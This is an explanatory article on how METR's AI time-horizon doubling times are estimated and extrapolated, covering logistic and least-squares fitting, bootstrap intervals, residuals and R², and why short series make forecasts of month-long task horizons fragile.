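# Extrapolating AI doubling times: how the curves are fitted, how the forecasts are evaluated, and why short series make both fragile

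## What a doubling-time extrapolation claims

To make a doubling-time extrapolation, a forecaster fits an exponential curve to past measurements of some quantity, calculates how long the quantity takes to double, and extends the curve to a future date. The best-known forecasts of this kind in artificial intelligence start from measurements by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete, based on how long a human professional would need to do them. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. People extend the trend to estimate when AI will manage month-long projects, when it might automate AI research, and how soon safety measures have to be ready.

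### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of a given length. The doubling time is the period over which that factor is two. Suppose the best AI model can complete one-hour tasks today, and the figure doubles every seven months:

| Months from now | Task length (hours) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
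| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 28 | 16 | 4 |

The first seven months add one hour and the last seven add eight, but the base-2 logarithm rises by one each time. A year contains 12/7 (about 1.7) doublings, so the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, every year. In general, with a starting value h₀ and a doubling time D, the value after time t is h₀ × 2^(t/D).

An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The scale also lets one chart show models with very different time horizons. METR estimates a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The second is 3,300 times the first, or a little under twelve doublings. On a linear axis tall enough to show o3, GPT-2 would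 be indistinguishable from zero.

Extending the line to a threshold H gives a crossing date D × log₂(H/h₀) from now, where D is the doubling time and h₀ is today's task length. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at seven months each. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so if the true doubling time is half the assumed one, the wait is half as long. Errors in the starting value matter less because the wait depends on it only logarithmically. Overstating today's task length tenfold removes 3.3 doublings from the wait, which at seven months each brings the crossing date forward by just under two years. An extrapolator can therefore tolerate fairly crude measurements, provided they are crude in the same way throughout and the rate is right.

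### What a time horizon measures

METR's measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses a fixed suite of 170 tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research. For example, a person takes three seconds to answer a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. It then had AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools, attempt the same tasks about eight times each.

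AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its estimated chance of success is one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of GPT-4, which has a horizon of about four minutes. This means that GPT-4, working alone, succeeds about half the time on a software task that takes a person four minutes.

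The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a human needs to do the task. They measure the task's difficulty, not how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. By METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits trivially into independent pieces.

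The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to someone who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's internal programming jobs.

The 50% in a time horizon describes success across a mixture of tasks, so a user with one specific job of that length can't assume it has an even chance of success. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who wants more reliability has to accept much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same rate.

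Finally, the number depends on the kind of task in the suite. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle software tasks of around two hours, but the same note puts its time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

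### Other quantities with a doubling time

Time horizons are one of many series with a reported doubling time. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) collected indicators of technical performance, research and investment, fitted an exponential curve to each, and reported the doubling times with error bars. The computation used to train frontier models, the best models of their day, doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem halved in size every three months, which is also an exponential trend. For task length, they give a doubling time of seven months. They compare these rates with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

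Growth in time horizons is often compared with Moore's law, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that transistors are physical things one can count, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. A different task suite or statistical model would give a different value. Computation is closer to a transistor count, so its doubling time rests on firmer measurements than a doubling time for task length, even when the two trends look alike on a chart.

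It is easy to move from claims about task length to claims about general capability without noticing. O'Neill and colleagues describe the seven-month trend as AI systems becoming over three times more capable each year, and extend it to models about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is correct for task length, but whether handling tasks 5,000 times longer means being 5,000 times more capable depends on how capability is defined. They also leave open whether the trend applies to real-world work. The METR note says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more labor to fix.

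### What people use the forecasts for

The most direct use of a doubling-time extrapolation is to estimate when the trend will cross a threshold. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to tasks of one working month and estimated that it would reach them between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The later METR note gives 2030 as the central date and describes that date and the slope of the trend as the most important numbers in the work. The date depends on the starting point. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes, 6.5 doublings at the paper's rate of 207 days each end in December 2028. The trend line itself reaches the threshold later, because o3 performed better than the long-run trend.

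Shorter forecasts work the same way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one made in January 2026 by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with wide error bars, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

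A more ambitious use is forecasting when AI research will be automated. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that in some economic models this compresses years of progress into months. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The METR note reports that in the group's own timelines model, changing a single parameter, which governs how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

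Many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what their models can do, so safety planners can use a trend line to estimate in advance when stricter safeguards will be due. At least one company has tied a commitment to the rate of progress instead of its level. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is crossed when progress reaches that rate, or looks set to, and automation is a plausible cause. If progress were counted in doublings, that would mean a doubling time half as long. Cotra judged in November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently" do so.

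Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rely less on the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND. They want governments to use the forecasts to help build scenarios, and to include time horizons among the indicators they watch. Their example of a trigger for rethinking plans is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Governments can check for such a trigger using only the current measurement, but they need the extrapolation when a response takes years to prepare.

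Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for slowing AI development, and name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates.

### The estimate in late 2026

In METR's first paper, from March 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for doubling every seven months.

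The new rate moves the projected date for crossing the one-month threshold from 2030, the central date from the original trend, to July 2027 at the latest. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the new rate. The July 2027 date counts those months from the day of the update.

Press reports on the update give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, which can confuse readers because the 2025 paper's headline figure is different. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with a larger task suite, gave for models released since 2023.

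The new rate also does not cover everything that METR tested, only work that a computer can check. The update added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For checkable work, the rate looks fairly stable under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

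All these dates rest on two claims. The first is that measured time horizons have so far stayed close to an exponential curve. This could have been false. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, a model's release date plays no part in the estimate of its horizon, so METR's method does not build in the exponential. For the same reason, the next model could fall off the curve. The second claim is that the doubling time will stay the same until the crossing date. No measurement can confirm this in advance, and forecasters usually support it by citing the close fit to past data.

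## From test results to a doubling time

METR first fits a separate logistic regression for each AI model to convert its passes and failures on test tasks into a time horizon. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons, plotted against the models' release dates, to get the doubling time.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

The logistic regression needs a human time and a success rate for every task. For the human time, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better than the arithmetic mean. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the TH1.1 suite lack usable timings, and for those METR uses an expert's estimate.

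Each AI attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For the eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, the mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

METR then assumes that the chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the model's chance of success. The regression estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β controls how steeply success falls off around that point, since the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β.

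Suppose a model has a horizon h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86. Its predicted success rate is 64% on half-hour tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. On the same curve, the horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 12 minutes for this model.

To find h and β, METR looks for the pair that makes the observed results most probable. In a 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the quantity it maximizes for each model:

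Σ w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over tasks, S is the share of attempts the model passed, and w is the task's weight. Tasks are weighted because the suite contains families of similar tasks, such as making 3×3 and 5×5 crosswords. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

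METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones. Standard item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school and aptitude tests, estimates how hard the questions are from everyone's answers together. METR doesn't need that step because it measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code also mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Horizons calculated before the fix, including the January 2026 figures in the example below, are therefore somewhat high for the strongest models.

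### From horizons to a trend line

Let d be a model's release date, counted in days, and let y be log₂ h. METR fits the line y = a + b × d by ordinary least squares, which means choosing a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. With d̄ and ȳ for the averages, the solution is:

b = Σ(d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(d − d̄)²

a = ȳ − b × d̄

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. An analyst who uses natural logarithms gets a different slope and has to divide ln 2 by it, but the doubling time comes out the same. The line reaches a threshold H on day

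d* = (log₂ H − a) / b

The slope formula multiplies each model's y-value by the distance between its date and the average date, so the earliest and latest models influence the result most. Taking logarithms first makes a factor-of-two error count equally whether a model's horizon is two seconds or two hours.

This fit uses only one number per model, its estimated horizon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) points out that METR treats each estimate as if it were the true value. A model with a very uncertain horizon therefore gets the same weight as a well-measured one.

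### A worked example with six models

The comparison table in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, has new horizons for seven models. Six of them had a longer horizon than any earlier model in the table. These six serve as a teaching example because they are few enough to fit by hand, but METR's own estimate uses more models. The release date for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from guyko81's *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, and the other dates come from Ge and colleagues.

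| Model | Release date | Days since first release | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 14, 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 6, 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 78 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 178 |
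| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 309 |

The average release day is 596.2 and the average logarithm is 5.424. The slope formula's numerator is 5,528 and its denominator is 757,071, so the slope b is 0.007302 doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/0.007302, or 137 days. The intercept a is 1.07, so the fitted line is at 2.1 minutes on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, and its base-2 logarithm is 13.29. The line reaches that value after (13.29 − 1.07)/0.007302 = 1,673 days, on October 12, 2027. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's measured 320 minutes instead of the line's 309 makes the date a week earlier.

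Least squares gives a shorter doubling time than the 151 days found by joining the first and last points, mainly because of GPT-4 1106. That model's horizon is 3.6 minutes, while the line joining the two points is at about ten minutes on the same date. The low value pulls the left end of the fitted line down, which makes the line steeper.

The same table gives the horizons that METR measured for these six models with its older TH1 suite: 5.4, 8.5, 56, 94, 138 and 289 minutes. Fitting those to the same dates gives a doubling time of 172 days and a crossing in June 2028. Changing only the measurements moves the forecast by more than eight months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days under TH1 to 131 under TH1.1. In both cases the newer suite lowered the GPT-4 horizons and raised those of recent models.

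### Which models count as frontier

A trend line for the frontier should leave out small, cheap models, because they don't show what the best AI can do. Analysts have to decide which models count as frontier. Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models and four near-frontier ones. METR had marked 15 of 28 models as state of the art in the data that Ge and colleagues used, and 11 of 14 for TH1.1.

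A model can make the list of 15 models by a small margin. In the paper by Kwa and colleagues, GPT-4 1106 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes. Claude 3 Opus came out a few months later with 6.4 minutes and didn't make the list, but GPT-4o made it next with 9.2 minutes.

A series that keeps only record-setting models can never fall or show a plateau. If no company released a better model for a year, the series would gain no points, and the fitted line would not change until the next record. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* instead charts the running maximum, the longest horizon so far, across 26 models. Sampling that maximum every month would add twelve identical values during such a year and make the fitted line flatter.

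Records also favor measurements that are too high by chance. Suppose two models with a true horizon of 100 minutes come out in the same month, and METR measures the first at 80 minutes and the second at 125. Only the second model sets a record. If this bias is constant throughout the series, it raises the whole line without changing the slope. If it is larger in later years, the estimated doubling time is too short.

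We have some reason to expect this, because more competing models give more chances for a lucky result. Ge and colleagues' list has three models from 2019 through 2022, two from 2023, and five each from 2024 and 2025. But the effect is probably smaller than the wide intervals around individual horizons suggest. METR gives every model the same tasks, so an unusually easy set helps all of them and creates little difference between them.

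In the six-model example, the record rule hardly affects the doubling time. The rule excludes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, because its horizon of 101 minutes was shorter than o3's 121. Including Claude Opus 4 changes the doubling time from 137 days to 138.

Gaps in coverage are a separate problem, because a model can't set a record if METR hasn't measured it. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

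### Dates, weights and success rates

METR dates each model by the day its developer first announced it. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitutes that OpenAI offered and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

The date when a company finished training a model would arguably be a better measure of technical progress than its release date, but companies rarely publish it. If the delay between training and release were constant, using training dates would move every point left by the same distance and leave the doubling time unchanged. If the delay instead shrank steadily by 90 days over the period of the six-model example, the training dates would span 1,076 days instead of 986, and the doubling time would be 149 days instead of 137. Kwa and colleagues used estimated training dates in one of their robustness checks, and the results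 were largely unchanged.

An analyst can also weight the models differently when fitting the trend line, for example by giving less influence to those with uncertain horizons. Kwa and colleagues report that this makes little difference to the fit.

The success curve shows how 80% horizons can be much shorter than 50% horizons and still double at almost the same rate. In base-2 logarithms, the 80% horizon is lower than the 50% horizon by 2/β. If β is the same for all models, the two trend lines are parallel and have the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues measured similar doubling times, 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. Because the 50% horizon is four to six times as long, the 80% line reaches any given threshold about 14 to 18 months after the 50% line.

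Two comparisons support forcing β to be the same. In a 2026 note, METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one shared β did best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared-β version did better than METR's standard one on 11 of them. With a shared β, the 50% and 80% doubling times are identical by construction, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the trend is robust.

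Isotonic regression allows them to differ because it assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. When guyko81 used it in place of the logistic curve, the 80% horizon doubled every 111 to 121 days, close to the roughly four months that guyko81 gives for METR's headline trend.

### The bootstrap and the published figures

To put an interval around the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. The method has three levels:

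1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw from the AI models' attempts.

Each sample gives a new set of horizons and a new trend line. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and took the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as the interval. The bootstrap draws whole families first because tasks in a family are alike. Treating five crossword tasks as five independent pieces of evidence would make the interval too narrow.

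In the current version of the paper, which covers models from GPT-2 to o3, the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. This means horizons grow by a factor of 3.4 per year, with a range of 2.9 to 4.6. The interval is fairly narrow given how uncertain the individual horizons are. If a sample happens to contain many easy tasks, all the horizons rise together, which moves the line up without tilting it much. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

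The interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from chance in the attempts. Every sample uses the same models and release dates, and is fitted with a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models too, but in a separate analysis of the crossing date.

Several other published doubling times from METR's data are based on different task suites, years and versions of the code. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's figures as of February 20, 2026, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. The latest figure for TH1.1 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which describes METR's fit as of October 2026, after the correction to the code.

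| Source and version | Models released | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, current version (TH1) | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 | 166–240 |
| METR, January 2026 (TH1) | Since 2019 | 195.8 | 162–223 |
| METR, January 2026 (TH1.1, with TH1 for the three oldest models) | Since 2019 | 196.5 | None given |
| METR, January 2026 (TH1) | Since 2023 | 165.3 | 129–211 |
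| METR, January 2026 (TH1.1) | Since 2023 | 130.8 | 107–161 |
| akimakimov, February 2026 (TH1.1, before the correction) | Since 2023 | 122.6 | 99.6–149.1 |
| Metavert, October 2026 (TH1.1, after the correction) | Since 2023 | 129 | 104–158 |

The six-model example's doubling time of 137 days is most comparable to the January 2026 figure of 130.8 days. Both use the same suite and cover the same period, but the January figure also includes the models that METR measured between late 2023 and early 2025.

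The TH1.1 estimate of 130.8 days falls just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211, but METR cautions against taking this as evidence that the two suites agree. The interval reflects how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks, so the two estimates should have been closer together than the interval implies. METR concludes that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

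## What residuals measure, and why forecasts are judged by them

The fitted line in the six-model example misses all six points. It runs below GPT-4 0314, well above GPT-4 1106, and within 4% of Claude Opus 4.5. The vertical gaps between the points and the line are called residuals. Forecasters use their overall size to judge how well an exponential curve describes the past, and they often treat it as evidence about the future too.

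### Calculating the residual statistics

For each model, let y be the base-2 logarithm of its measured horizon and ŷ = a + b × d the height of the line on its release date. The residual is

e = y − ŷ

A positive residual means that the model did better than the line predicts. Because y is a base-2 logarithm, residuals are measured in doublings. A residual of +1 means that the measured horizon is twice the line's value, and −1 means that it is half.

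| Model | Measured (log₂) | Line (log₂) | Residual (doublings) | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 1.81 | 1.07 | +0.74 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 1.85 | 2.80 | −0.95 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.91 | 6.28 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| o3 | 6.92 | 6.65 | +0.27 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 7.74 | 7.47 | +0.27 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.32 | 8.27 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The residuals from a least-squares line always add up to zero, so analysts square them before combining them. With n for the number of models and ȳ for the average of y, the usual summaries are:

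- Residual sum of squares: RSS = Σe²
- Mean squared error: MSE = RSS / n
- Residual standard error: s = √(RSS / (n − 2))
- R² = 1 − RSS / Σ(y − ȳ)²

In the example, RSS is 1.73 and the mean squared error is 0.29. The square root of the mean squared error is 0.54 doublings, but this understates the scatter because the fitting procedure chose a and b to bring the line as close as possible to these points. With only two models, the line would go through both and leave no residuals, however noisy the measurements were. Dividing RSS by n − 2 instead of n corrects for the two fitted numbers and gives a residual standard error of √(1.73/4), or 0.66 doublings. The correction raises the estimate by more than a fifth here, but it would be negligible in a series of hundreds of points.

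A miss of 0.66 doublings means the measured horizon is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.6. The line takes 90 days to rise that much, so a typical miss is equivalent to a model arriving three months early or late.

R² compares the line with a cruder model of the data, in which every AI model has the same horizon. The average logarithm corresponds to a horizon of 43 minutes. The squared distances from that average add up to 42.10, and those from the line add up to 1.73. R² is therefore 1 − 1.73/42.10, or 0.96, which means that release dates account for 96% of the variation in the logarithms.

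Small samples can produce a high R² by luck. In a 1973 magazine article, *The coefficient of determination exposed!*, Hahn tabulated how often this happens when two quantities are unrelated. With three points, R² reaches 0.976 one time in ten. With six, it reaches 0.84 only one time in a hundred, so the example's 0.96 would be very unlikely without a trend. But nobody was proposing that there was no trend. The comparison also assumes that the points could have come in any order, whereas a series of only record-setting models has to rise.

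### Why forecasters rely on residuals

The natural way to judge a forecasting method is to measure its forecast errors, the gaps between its predictions and later results. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing methods in the situations where people will use them, with criteria set in advance and a large sample of forecast errors. Someone extrapolating AI doubling times can rarely do this. When METR first extended its trend to month-long tasks, in March 2025, the earliest date in its forecast range was more than three years away. Anyone planning in 2025 for systems that could do such tasks needed another way to decide how far to trust the trend.

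An analyst could instead hide the latest results, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. But this leaves less data for the fit, and data is already scarce. Hiding two models from the six-model example leaves four, and METR's first paper had only 12 frontier models. Ge and colleagues, who had 15, judged their curves by how closely they matched the data used to fit them. They call this limitation inevitable with so few models, point out that METR's study has it too, and want later results to be used to choose between the competing curves.

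Residuals are also easy to obtain. Least squares minimizes RSS, so any statistics program that fits the line has already computed them. According to the guide *Linear regression models*, the root mean squared error normally takes precedence over other statistics when analysts compare models, and it is also the quantity that fitting minimizes. Forecasters who rely on it are therefore judging the curve by a measure that fitting has already made as favorable as possible.

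Kwa and colleagues at METR say they chose an exponential curve "because the fit is very good", with an R² of at least 0.96 across different versions of the data and method. Ge and colleagues cite an R² of 0.98 and report that METR takes it as strong evidence of exponential growth. When METR moved to the larger task suite in January 2026, it compared R² again and found it slightly lower.

O'Neill and colleagues also depend on the past fit. They fitted an exponential curve to METR's 80% horizons for 2019 to 2025 and extended it to 2030, but they had no results from after 2025 to check the extension against.

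### Longer series have a higher R²

R² depends on how much time the series covers as well as on how closely the points follow the line. Suppose a straight line is exactly right, with slope b, and models scatter around it with standard deviation σ. If V is the variance of the release dates, then R² will be approximately

b²V / (b²V + σ²)

Adding earlier or later models to the series increases V. R² then rises toward 1 even if σ, the size of a typical miss, stays the same.

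Hahn demonstrates this with simulated data. A line fitted to points with X-values from 10 to 20 has an R² of 0.89, while a line fitted only to those between 14 and 16 has an R² of 0.21, although the same rule generated them with the same amount of noise. *Factors that Influence the Value of the Coefficient of Determination* (Cornell and Berger, 1987) also lists the range of X among the study design features that change R².

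The formula shows how strong the effect is for doubling times. The table assumes evenly spaced release dates and a scatter of 0.66 doublings, the value from the six-model example.

| Rise of the line over the series | Expected R² |
|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 0.43 |
| 5 doublings | 0.83 |
| 11 doublings | 0.96 |
| 20 doublings | 0.99 |

METR's original trend line rises by about 11 doublings between GPT-2 and o3. Over that range, an R² of 0.96 would correspond to a typical model missing the line by a factor of about 1.6, and even an R² of 0.98 would correspond to a typical miss of a factor of 1.4. These misses are small compared with the 3,300-fold growth over the whole period, but they matter when forecasting whether next year's best model will have a horizon of 20 hours or 30.

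R² can fall when the fit improves. A line fitted to only the four 2025 models in the example has a residual standard error of 0.34 doublings, about half that of the line fitted to all six. But its R² is lower, 0.93 instead of 0.96, because the four models cover nine months instead of almost three years.

The same effect led to a dispute about another chart in METR's paper. The chart plots the average success rate of AI models on each task against the time humans need for it, and the fitted line has an R² of 0.83. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 blog post, argued that the good fit came from tasks that take people less than a minute. A reader removed those tasks and refitted the line. The slope hardly changed, from a drop in success of 7.2 percentage points per doubling of task length to 7.6, but R² fell to 0.51.

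A researcher involved in the METR study replied that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R². If every task took humans 47 minutes, task length could not explain any of the differences in success, and R² would be zero. METR had written the short tasks partly because they would raise R² if the relationship was real.

This is a legitimate reason for adding them, because a real relationship is easier to detect over a wide range. Earlier models help a trend line in the same way, since a longer series gives a more precise estimate of the slope. But an R² from a six-year series can't be compared with one from a nine-month series, and neither measures the size of the errors. Hahn recommends the residual standard error for this, because it is in the same units as the predicted quantity.

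### The worst miss depends on the scale

The residual standard error depends on whether analysts measure misses in doublings or in minutes, and the two scales rank the same six misses differently. In the next table, each model's share is its squared miss divided by the sum of all six squared misses.

| Model | Miss (doublings) | Share of squared error | Miss (minutes) | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
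| GPT-4 0314 | +0.74 | 31% | +1.4 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 1106 | −0.95 | 52% | −3.4 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.37 | 8% | −17.6 | 14% |
| o3 | +0.27 | 4% | +20.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | +0.27 | 4% | +36.1 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.05 | 0.2% | +11.2 | 6% |

On the logarithmic scale, GPT-4 1106 has the largest residual. The line predicts 7.0 minutes, almost twice the measured 3.6, and this miss accounts for more than half the squared error even though it is only about three minutes. GPT-5 is 36 minutes above the line, which dominates the total error when measured in minutes but is only about a quarter of a doubling.

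The choice of scale also affects which curve is fitted. Least squares on logarithms gives substantial weight to the two GPT-4 models, while least squares on minutes would give them almost none and fit mainly the 2025 models. METR fitted its line to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to raw horizons. This difference is one reason Ge and colleagues describe their own comparison of the two curves' errors as unfair.

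The logarithmic scale is a good choice for estimating a growth rate. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4 0314 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, around an estimate of 3.5. For Claude Opus 4.5 it runs from 170 to 729 minutes, around 320. In both cases, the top of the interval is roughly twice the estimate, so the two measurements are about equally uncertain in doublings. In minutes, the second interval is more than a hundred times as wide as the first, so if errors in minutes were weighted equally, the fit would depend mostly on the least certain measurements.

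People who use a forecast may still care about the size of its error in hours of work. GPT-4 1106's miss was three minutes in 2023. At a predicted horizon of one working month (167 hours), the same proportional miss would put the model's actual horizon at 86 hours.

### From a good fit to a credible forecast

Small residuals describe the past. To get from them to a credible forecast, a forecaster needs four premises:

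1. The curve has the right shape.
2. One growth rate holds throughout, from the first data point to the forecast date.
3. The data points are accurate.
4. The scatter of past points around the curve shows how large future errors will be.

If all four are true, the six-model example supports a fairly precise forecast. The line reaches a one-month horizon on October 12, 2027. A typical miss corresponds to 90 days, so the first model with a one-month horizon should appear between about mid-July 2027 and early January 2028.

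A high R² supports these premises less than it seems to. The squares of the numbers one to six (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36) lie exactly on a curve, yet a straight line fitted to them has an R² of 0.96, the same as in the six-model example. Extended to the twelfth square, the line predicts 75 instead of 144.

The order of the residuals gives a better warning in this case. They run +3.3, −0.7, −2.7, −2.7, −0.7, +3.3, a U shape which shows that the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. For data collected over time, OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* recommends checking whether neighboring residuals tend to be alike. In the six-model example, one positive residual is followed by two negative and then three positive, but with so few points this grouping could easily be luck.

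There is nevertheless a reasonable case for each premise.

The first argument for an exponential shape is that METR's method did not have to produce one. *How to game the METR plot* disputes this. It suggests that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the S-shaped success curve used to calculate horizons, and it reproduces the trend using only each model's overall accuracy. In reply, a METR employee used a different success curve and still got exponential growth. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and found a similar trend.

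The employee explained that models' raw scores had risen at a roughly steady rate on tasks whose lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The post's author then largely dropped the objection to the success curve. METR chose the spread of task lengths, but the steady rise in scores is a fact about AI models. If scores had stalled for a year, the trend would have flattened. Nguyen and Fithian criticize other parts of the method but do not challenge the exponential growth.

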